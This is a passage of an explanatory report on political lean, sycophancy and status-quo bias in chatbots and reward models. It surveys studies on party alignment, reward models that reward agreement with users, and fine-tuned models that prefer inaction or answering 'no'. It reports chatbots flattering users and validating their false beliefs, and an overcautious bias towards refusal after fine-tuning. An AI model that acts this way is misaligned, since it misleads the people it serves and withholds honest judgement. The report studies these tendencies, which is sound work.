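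In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing parties. So a left lean can persist even on concrete proposals. But the models were older and mostly small, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and many motions only ask a government to act or express a view, which may make them closer to Smartvote questions than to bills.

The lean also varied by subject, which a single left–right score would hide. Chen and colleagues used the votes to place models on the scales that political scientists use for parties. In the Netherlands, the models were near the centre-left on economics but much more moderate than the progressive parties on cultural questions.

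The models' support for a motion also depended on which party was said to have proposed it. Chen and colleagues attributed the same text to each party in turn and compared support with that for the unattributed version. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini was less supportive when the motion was attributed to a right-wing party. A model like this could oppose a policy because of its sponsor, with no leaning for or against keeping the present law.

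### Sweden's election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, tested what models write rather than how they vote. The researchers combined 107 political issues with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, essays and social media posts. They worded each request in neutral, positive and negative versions and gave them all to six models, for a total of 148,302 requests. A separate model rated the answers from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against), though the researchers had not yet finished checking its ratings against human judgements.

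When the request was neutral, GPT wrote mainly neutral or mixed text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mainly one-sided support on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mainly against any proposal. Most of the proposals would change Swedish law, so these results seem to be evidence against a general resistance to change in the models.

The wording may explain much of it, however. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of neutral wording, a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already invites a case in favour. The five models other than Grok also averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Those proposals are politically opposed, so the models seem to have argued for whatever the prompt mentioned.

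The researchers measured the average distance between each model's positions on 97 issues and those of Sweden's eight parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, with distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the result as no clear preference for any party.

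This middle position comes partly from the scale. Parties could score −2, −1, +1 or +2, but never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0, which is 1 point away from a party that agreed with a proposal and 2 points from one that agreed completely. So it would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, without taking a centrist position on anything. GPT, the most balanced of the six, was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Center Party.

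Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. For example, it scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, says that most companies seem to aim for "fairly neutral and inoffensive texts", and that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views.

Grok's positions that were conservative in the party-political sense did not always defend the status quo. It opposed adding a third legal gender, a position that would keep the law as it was, but it strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which would change the law.

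Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. Perhaps models adjust to the centre of each country's politics. Or they may give much the same answers everywhere, which look moderate in Sweden and left-wing in the United States because Swedish politics is generally further to the left.

### Do reward models lean left too?

Reward models may have political leanings. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), using 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had one left-wing and one right-wing statement on matching topics. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average.

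The researchers also trained reward models to recognise true statements about science and everyday facts, without human preference data. These models leaned left in 11 of 12 cases, even after the researchers removed the little political content they found. So a left lean in a reward model doesn't have to come from raters' politics.

The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the figures below, where a negative number means that left-wing statements scored higher:

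| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Left-wing statements about climate change scored especially high in the first group. Right-wing statements about tax scored slightly higher than left-wing ones in both groups. On unions, the lean was reliably stronger than the general lean only in the reward models trained on true statements.

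A year later, Elle (2025) reached a conclusion in *Reward Model Perspectives* that seems hard to reconcile with this. Elle compared seven public reward models with American survey answers from 60 social groups. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education. They also matched people on low incomes relatively well, and people with strong political views on either side relatively poorly.

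One reward model, UltraRM, appears in both studies, so different models can't be the whole explanation. The methods also differ. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposing statements scored higher. Elle turned the scores for every possible answer to a survey question into percentages, then measured how closely these matched the share of each group that chose each answer.

Suppose a reward model gives 55 per cent to a left-wing answer and 45 per cent to a right-wing one. Liberals choose the left-wing answer 90 per cent of the time, while a more divided group chooses it 48 per cent of the time. Fulay and colleagues' method would classify the reward model as left-leaning, while Elle's would place it much closer to the divided group (alignment 0.93) than to the liberals (0.65), even though the divided group leans slightly right.

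Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this effect in 43 language models. When they averaged over different orders of the answer options, base models spread their choices almost evenly, whatever the question. Models therefore seemed to match whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. In the American opinion surveys that Elle's questions came from, these groups included people on low incomes and political moderates. This effect probably explains part of Elle's result, but Elle did not test for it.

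*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models also inherit some of their values from their base models. Two reward models built on different base models may therefore score the same answer differently, even after identical preference training.

Knowing which answer scores higher is more useful for predicting the effect of training than knowing which group the percentages resemble. Training can amplify a 55 to 45 split like this one into a strong habit of giving the left-wing answer, and the chatbot would then no longer resemble the divided group.

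Elle also tested whether reward models favour stereotypes, which is closer to system justification because stereotypes can make unequal positions look deserved. UltraRM scored stereotyped sentences above ones that contradicted the stereotype for every group tested, while several other reward models showed no clear preference. UltraRM also favoured left-wing political statements in Fulay and colleagues' study, so a reward model can apparently favour left-wing policies and still prefer descriptions of people that help to justify a hierarchy.

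### Lean and attachment are separate

A model's answers can combine these attitudes without contradiction. Suppose someone asks whether to vote for a bill that would tax large inheritances more heavily:

> People's wealth should depend much less on who their parents were. But this bill could force some families to sell their firms, and the finance ministry's experts advise against it. I would vote no.

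This answer supports a progressive principle, rejects a specific change and expresses trust in an established institution. The model would look left-wing on a questionnaire about equality but cautious on a ballot. Barmettler compares the models' behaviour on the referendums to that of "cautious civil servants", who might well answer this way.

The Swiss results can be used to measure lean and resistance to change separately. A model's lean is the difference between its support for progressive and conservative proposals, and its openness to change is its average support for both, so neither can be calculated from the other. Grok approved 9 per cent of the progressive proposals and 6 per cent of the conservative ones, which gives a lean of only 3 points and average support of about 7 per cent. A model that approved every progressive proposal and no conservative ones would have a lean of 100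 points and average support of 50 per cent.

Trust in institutions should be tested separately from political lean. The eight models agreed with the Swiss government's recommendation on between 48 and 89 per cent of the referendums. But DeepSeek, the model at 89 per cent, agreed with Die Mitte, a centrist party, almost as often (88 per cent). Barmettler therefore attributes the agreement to centrism rather than deference. Researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the bill the same and changing only what the government recommends.

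A left lean counts against the crude idea that chatbots defend every inequality they are asked about, but it is weak evidence about whether they favour existing law. Norway has a wealth tax and Sweden does not. A model that leaned left but did not favour existing law would support the tax in both countries. A model that had no lean but favoured existing law would support keeping the tax in Norway and advise against introducing it in Sweden. An audit that covered only Norway would count both models as left-wing.

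## Does agreeing with the user defend the status quo?

Chatbots often agree with whoever is talking to them, so approval-based training may teach them to follow the user's views rather than defend the status quo. If raters reward agreement, a chatbot should criticise inheritance to users who think it unfair and defend it to users who think it fair. Models do lean towards the views that users express, but the lean was very small in an audit of real ChatGPT accounts before the 2026 American midterm elections.

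### Following the user or following the law

Suppose two people ask whether it is fair that some people inherit large fortunes. One adds that she finds it scandalous, and a sycophantic chatbot replies:

> You're right to be angry. Heirs did nothing to earn that money, and it buys them a head start that hard work can't match.

The other adds that he is saving to leave something to his children, and the same chatbot replies:

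> That's what makes inheritance fair. You earned the money, and providing for your family is one of the best things you can do with it.

A purely agreeable chatbot would still give each of these two people the same answer in a country where the state took large estates. With both people, a chatbot that favoured existing arrangements would defend inheritance where it was the law and be more critical of it where it wasn't.

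The two accounts are hard to tell apart if most users accept the arrangements they live under. Suppose 80 per cent of users approve of inheritance in a country that allows it, but only 30 per cent do in a country that doesn't. A chatbot that always agreed with the user would defend inheritance in 80 per cent of its answers in the first country and 30 per cent in the second. An auditor who compared the two countries would find a 50-point gap in favour of existing law, even though the chatbot's answers depended only on each user's opinion. The chatbot would mostly attack a law that most users disliked.

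The accounts also coincide when the user gives no opinion. With no view to agree with, a chatbot falls back on a default answer that training will have fitted to most raters. If most raters grew up with private inheritance and think it normal, an answer that pleases them may also defend existing inheritance law.

Flattering a user can also mean disagreeing with them. In an example from Cheng (2025), a user admits to doing something wrong and the model replies that they did nothing wrong. The reply contradicts the user but tells them what they probably hoped to hear. Similarly, if a tenant writes, "I'm poor because I never worked hard enough," a chatbot could agree or offer comfort. Both answers could be sycophantic, but agreeing would make the tenant's poverty look deserved and the system look fair, while offering comfort might mean blaming high rents.

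### Do models repeat users' political views?

Ethan Perez and colleagues published the best-known test of whether models agree with the user in 2022. In each question, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language processing research. They found that models trained on human feedback tended to choose the position that matched the user's description.

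The agreement could also have had causes other than approval. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of question to Google's PaLM models. Larger models agreed with the user more often, and training on example answers also increased agreement.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often each version sided with the user, averaged over the three subjects. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50 per cent.

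| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Even the base models sided with the user more than 70 per cent of the time. That makes sense, because base models predict text, and someone who introduces himself as a lifelong conservative usually goes on to express conservative opinions. Preference training added 7.2 points for Tülu 3, mainly on philosophy questions, but little or nothing for the other two models. OLMo 3's largest increase came after preference training, when its developers rewarded answers that a program could check.

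These scores leave out balanced answers, because Yang and colleagues discarded any response that did not reach a clear conclusion. A chatbot that gave a balanced answer 95 times in 100 and sided with the user the other five times would score 100 per cent. The test therefore shows which side a model takes when it takes one, but not how often it would agree with a radical or a conservative.

A model has more room to show degrees of agreement when it comments on a piece of writing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on short arguments. They then repeated the request, adding a sentence in which the user said they really liked or really disliked the argument. Comments on the same argument became more positive when the user said they liked it and more negative when the user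 said they disliked it. A user who said they liked an argument for abolishing inheritance would presumably have received more praise for it than one who said they disliked it.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of this behaviour in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. The most influential features changed that chance by about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential.

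Six points is enough to matter if training amplifies it, and Shapira and colleagues found that training can amplify agreement with false beliefs. But the same raters rewarded truthfulness, which often requires disagreement. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often, though Claude 2 repeated them more often over the course of its reinforcement learning.

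Researchers at Meta have since examined three sets of comparisons. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the winning answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. A positive margin means that raters tended to reward agreement:

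| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Contested claims about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested claims about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Mistaken claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common result in all three sets. It was stronger for contested moral claims, which probably include "inheritance is unfair". Raters also rewarded agreement more when the user seemed closed to other views, so committed radicals and defenders of the status quo may both get more agreement than people who are unsure.

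The differences between the columns may come from who did the rating. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer, so the voter is usually the person whose opinion the answer supports or disputes. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. The raters for Community Alignment were recruited in five countries specifically for a study of differences in values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this made the raters think harder about values when choosing. If the choice of raters does explain the differences, a company that trains on its users' own votes may get a chatbot that agrees with its users, while one that employs raters and instructs them to be even-handed may get a more balanced chatbot.

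Reward models can add biases beyond those in the human ratings. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that sycophancy persisted in the five recent reward models they tested. A simple correction reduced other biases, such as a preference for long or short answers, but did not work well for sycophancy. The reward models also gave lower scores to factual answers that began by admitting uncertainty, even when the answer was correct. If they treat political answers the same way, firm agreement with the user could outscore a careful survey of both sides.

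### Agreement in everyday advice

Most people who ask a chatbot for help don't state their politics, but their questions still contain assumptions. Someone who asks how to keep a house in the family assumes that houses can stay in families, and the chatbot may accept that assumption.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured this kind of agreement as part of what they call social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. They compared 11 models' answers to requests for personal advice with answers that people had written:

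| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 88% | 60% |

A chatbot that accepts the user's framing could support the status quo without mentioning politics. If a nurse asked how to live on low pay, it would give her budgeting tips, but if she asked how to make her hospital pay fairly, it would answer as if her pay were unfair. Accepting the user's framing therefore favours existing arrangements only to the extent that users' questions do. The effect could still be large, because people who take an arrangement for granted will rarely ask questions that challenge it.

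Cheng and colleagues also count hedging as sycophancy, because it avoids confronting the user. By that definition, a balanced answer on inheritance could be a cautious form of agreement, used when the chatbot doesn't know the user's opinion. The two accounts would then share a cause, because the same tendency to avoid giving offence would make the chatbot agree with users who state a view and give balanced answers to those who don't.

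To check that models were not just applying unusual moral standards, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 personal conflicts from Reddit in which readers had sided with the person who posted, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view. On average, models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of the pairs. A political version of this test might use a dispute over a legal rent rise. A chatbot that told both the landlord and the tenant they were in the right would be agreeing with the user. One that sided with the landlord in both versions might be basing its answers on the law.

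Some of what ELEPHANT counts as sycophancy is ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, criticises ELEPHANT for scoring warm replies as more sycophantic. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a check on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. In politics too, a model can kindly tell a critic of inheritance "I can see why this makes you angry" without taking a position on whether inheritance is fair.

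Training a model to be warm can nevertheless make it more likely to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to reply more warmly and compared them with the originals. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instructions for producing warmer replies, which were to use empathy, reassurance and an informal style while keeping every fact unchanged. The warm models' error rates were still 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. According to a summary by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), the warm models were also 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

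If raters reward a friendly manner, the chatbot may learn to agree with whoever is speaking, including a user who wrongly believes that officials rig every election. An inoffensive answer to that user would damage an institution's reputation, which is a problem for the claim that inoffensive answers defend the social order.

### ChatGPT before the midterms

Researchers at Princeton University used real accounts to test whether ChatGPT follows its users' politics (Center for Information Technology Policy, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers about their politics but did not give ChatGPT these answers, so it could only infer their views from earlier conversations.

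A browser extension then asked ChatGPT the same questions four times from each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. Two language models, which were not told whether memory was on, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

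ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers used the difference between two answers with memory off as a baseline. Turning memory on increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. If the shift was the same size for both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers less than a fifth of a point apart.

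The shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of the 576 answers to questions about how to vote made an outright recommendation, so ChatGPT did not obviously tell Democrats and Republicans what they wanted to hear. If its ordinary answers do favour existing arrangements, a shift this small would hardly change the answers that critics of those arrangements get.

The audit may understate how far ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so the baseline answers may already have been slightly personalised. Users who state their opinion in the question might also get more agreement than users whose opinion ChatGPT has to infer. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points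 across 14 models. They count agreement as inappropriate when the user's claim needs correction or qualification.

Party slant is also only a rough guide to whether an answer defends the status quo. When the user was a Republican, a more favourable account of the administration's tariffs defended current policy, while a more favourable account of plans to abolish a federal agency supported change. The results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, don't separate these cases.

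### An experiment to separate the two accounts

To tell the accounts apart, researchers could again compare a country where families inherit freely with one where the state takes large estates and parliament is considering a proposal to allow private inheritance. This time, the user would call private inheritance unfair, call it fair or give no opinion, and then ask the model to assess it. Judges who had not seen the prompt would rate how fair each answer made private inheritance look, from 1 to 9.

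This works because the same opinion supports the status quo in one country and challenges it in the other. Someone who approves of inheritance is defending the law where inheritance exists, but is asking for reform where it is only a proposal. In the invented results below, the first number in each pair is the rating where inheritance is a proposal, and the second is the rating where it is the law:

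| What shapes the answers | User is critical | User gives no view | User approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
| A preference for what exists | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Agreement, with existing law as the default | 3, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 7 |
| Both, whatever the user says | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 8 |
| Consistent balance | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If agreement with the user fully explains the ratings, they should change with the user's opinion but not with the law. If a preference for existing arrangements fully explains them, the reverse should be true. If a chatbot favored existing law only when users gave no opinion, an experiment in which every user stated one would miss that preference.

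When both forces operate, the chatbot agrees with everyone, but more strongly with people who defend the present law. A user who approves of inheritance gets an answer 3 points to their side of the midpoint of 5 where inheritance is the law, but only 1 point where it is a proposal. For a critic of inheritance, the two numbers are swapped. Critics of the present law would get some agreement in every conversation and might never notice that its defenders get more.

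Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. Cheng and colleagues varied which side of a conflict the user was on, but the conflicts were personal and involved no law to change. Researchers at the University of Waterloo varied whether a policy already existed, but could not rule out that the model was agreeing with a user who seemed committed to the policy. Extending either study to vary both in one set of prompts would take fairly little extra work.

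Judges should rate an answer's statements about the arrangement separately from any sympathy for the user, and keep the balanced answers that Yang and colleagues discarded. Researchers could check whether the chatbot responded to the stated opinions at all by borrowing a measure from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), in which participants rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views.

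The results would have to be weighted by how often real users give an opinion. Suppose the chatbot uses existing law as its default, as in the third row of the table, and 70 per cent of users give no opinion. Those users would get answers 2 points more favourable to inheritance in the country where it was the law, and the rest would get the same answers in both countries. The average gap would be 1.4 points. If only 10 per cent of users gave no opinion, the gap would be 0.2 points, so the same chatbot would do much less to defend the status quo.

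## Is approval-based training the cause?

Even if a chatbot gives system-justifying answers, approval-based training may not be the cause. Several kinds of training and instruction shape a chatbot's answers, and any of them could have this effect.

### Five possible sources

If a chatbot always describes its country's inheritance law as a reasonable settlement, there are several possible causes. Its base model may have learned this from newspapers and legal textbooks, which mostly explain the law as it stands. The people who wrote the example answers used in training may have taken the law for granted, or the raters may have preferred reassuring answers. Some companies also have a model judge answers against written principles, and a principle about respecting institutions could have had the same result. The company may also have put an instruction in the system prompt, the text a chatbot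 receives before each conversation, which users normally don't see.

Comparing different companies' chatbots does little to separate the effects of these sources, because the companies may differ in all five and may have trained their chatbots on one another's output.

Comparing versions of a single model is more informative. If a habit is missing from the base model but present in the chat version, pretraining alone can't explain it. But to isolate the effect of training on approval, researchers need a version saved after the model was trained on example answers and before it was trained on human comparisons of answers. Most companies don't publish one, so much of the evidence compares only the base model with the chat version.

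### Does fine-tuning make models prefer inaction?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their first experiment, they gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four chat models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices. The other nine set a person's own interests against a group's, such as whether to save water during a drought.

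The models were more altruistic than people in the second kind of dilemma. In the moral dilemmas, they chose inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. The models also favoured inaction when the researchers repeated the test with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and again with 491 participants and everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports responses to dilemmas, including one about someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option in such cases about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on.

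The models also had a stronger tendency than people to answer "no". In the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between questions about doing something and questions about not doing it. For the four models, the average difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's chat version and with Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to PsyPost, the chat version had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", while the base model and Centaur did not. Since Centaur had also been fine-tuned, fine-tuning in itself can't explain the biases. Maier blames the effort to match what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

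That description fits approval-based training and training on example answers equally well. Meta used both, along with safety training, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The base model's result is also hard to interpret, because a model that answered yes or no almost at random would show no bias on average. The experiment also covered only one family of models. Lee and colleagues add that there were only 13 paired dilemmas, which mostly set good consequences against moral rules. Their larger test covers more kinds of conflict, but only in finished models, so it can't help locate the source of the bias.

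Cheung and colleagues give good reason to suspect that fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 prefer inaction. It remains open whether raters' approval caused this preference, and whether the same training makes existing laws look fairer.

### Political lean before and after training

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes. Models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback were closer to liberals and to people with more education and higher incomes. For many questions, the newest of these, text-davinci-003, also assigned nearly all the probability to a single answer. It gave more than 99 per cent probability to approving of President Biden, when the public was sharply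 divided.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of approval, although the near-unanimity looks like amplification. OpenAI had trained two of the models to imitate example answers and highly rated outputs, and only text-davinci-003 had been through reinforcement learning with a reward model. It is also doubtful that the base models started out moderate, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their choices quite evenly across the answer options. Part of the apparent shift from moderate to liberal may therefore have been a shift from no clear opinion to some opinion.

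In *Only a Little to the Left*, Mats Faulborn and colleagues (2025) classified 88,110 answers from 11 models, avoiding multiple choice in much of the study. Instruction-trained models generally leaned further left than models without that training, although the scores often changed with the wording of the prompt. "Instruction training" here covers both training on example answers and training on preferences, so this study can't separate their effects either.

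The difference doesn't always appear. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put models through 20 role-play scenarios about subjects such as forming a union, and scored their values from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). The model they list as "Qwen Base" scored 25.71 and its instruction-trained counterpart 26.10.

OLMo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the versions saved during training. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) gave each version 239 statements from European voting guides and grouped the answers into eight policy areas. In all eight, the base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, though usually less strongly. For example, it favoured a larger welfare state and opposed restrictions on migration.

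The researchers also sorted samples of the training data by political slant:

| Training data for OLMo 3 | Left-leaning texts for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining text | 1.8 |
| Later, more selective pretraining text | 1.7 |
| Example answers | 6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 4.5 |

The example answers were the most lopsided, so the lean probably didn't originate in approval-based training. However, these ratios reveal little about what the model learned from the comparisons, because either side's answers could be preferred more often even when most answers lean left. Ceron and colleagues also found that the positions in each dataset closely matched those of the model trained on it, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 for OLMo 3. Each correlation is based on only eight policy areas, and a match doesn't prove that the data caused the opinions.

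### Which stage teaches neutrality?

The claim about approval is more about whether answers are balanced than about which side they favour, and *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to testing it. The researchers trained four base models themselves, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. At points throughout training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In a sample of 100, two of the researchers agreed with its classifications 92 per cent of the time.

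The first stage used one of two sets of example answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca is a set of tasks and answers that a language model generated. Training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. The models copied the stances in their training data, since about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

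The researchers then added preference training, using two popular sets of comparisons and three methods: DPO, a related method called SimPO, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. If approval taught models to avoid verdicts, neutrality should have risen. With one of the two sets, UltraFeedback, it fell on all three topics they report in detail:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
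|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 points | −13 points | −10 points |
| Immigration | −10 points | −12 points | −17 points |
| Climate change | −18 points | −10 points | −24 points |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems too modest a word for a fall of 24 points. Either way, the changes count against the claim. A language model, not a person, rated the answers in UltraFeedback, but opinions also stayed fairly stable with the second set, where Anthropic's crowdworkers made the choices.

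This seems to be because the winning and losing answers rarely took different positions. They differed mostly in length, tone and style, so the comparisons gave the model little information about which position to take. To check, the researchers had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always marked the same side as the winner. With these pairs, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points when supportive answers won. When opposing answers won, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO had a smaller effect, and PPO had almost none because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

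This is good evidence that preference training can change a model's positions but often doesn't. However, it leaves out the most relevant case, because the researchers never paired a neutral answer with a committed one. If raters regularly saw such pairs and picked the neutral answer, the method that moved support by 53 points might increase neutrality just as much.

The study separates the effect of the approval stage from that of the example answers, but this doesn't establish the original cause. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human approval, using raters who had instructions about controversial topics. When Llama learned neutrality from those answers, it may have been indirectly learning what the raters liked, or what OpenAI told them to like. A developer could therefore skip approval-based training and still end up with its effects by training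 on such answers.

A habit can also first appear at the approval stage. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message from a user who is about to flip a fair coin. Heads will mean a harmless request and tails a harmful one, or the reverse. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. An unbiased prediction would give heads and tails equal probability, but most of the chat models Nguyen tested gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the harmless request.

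In OLMo 3.1 32B, this preference was nearly absent from the base model and no stronger after training on example answers. It jumped after DPO, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. A sister model designed for long reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. Its comparisons ranked the quality of reasoning, while the first model's ranked chat answers, so the content of the comparisons probably mattered more than the method.

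Nguyen tested requests such as help with fraud, and avoiding those is very different from defending inheritance. Nguyen also doesn't report whether people or models picked the winning chat answers. But the result does show that example answers don't always settle how a model answers before approval-based training begins.

Some habits get stronger at every stage of training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. The share of questions on which it kept giving the same answer rose from 17.8 per cent in the base model to 35.8 per cent after training on example answers, 46.2 per cent after preference training and 51.5 per cent at the end of training. A tendency to present the existing law as the obvious answer could build up in the same way, in which case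 no single stage would be the cause.

### Pretraining and luck

Approval training might also strengthen a tendency the base model already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this idea for 32 cognitive biases, including status quo bias. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, and trained each on its own set of example answers and, separately, on the other's. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, which suggests that the biases came mainly from the base model. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

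That is a finding about the 32 biases taken together, and no approval data were involved. The scores for status quo bias are much less tidy. The researchers repeated each training run three times, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the order in which the model sees its examples. Scores could range from −1, a consistent preference for change, to 1, a consistent preference for the existing option:

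| Base model and example answers | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, its own examples | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, T5's examples | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| T5, its own examples | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| T5, OLMo's examples | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

Someone who had run only the third version of the first row would have reported that these examples make OLMo favour the status quo, but the first version alone would have led them to report the opposite. Companies usually release only one version of a model, so when a base model and its chat version differ in status quo bias, some of the difference may be due to chance. The same applies to Cheung and colleagues' comparison of the Llama versions, although results from a different test of bias might vary less.

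### Balance as company policy

Companies may also produce balanced answers on purpose. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that wants those contracts has a financial reason to avoid verdicts on political questions.

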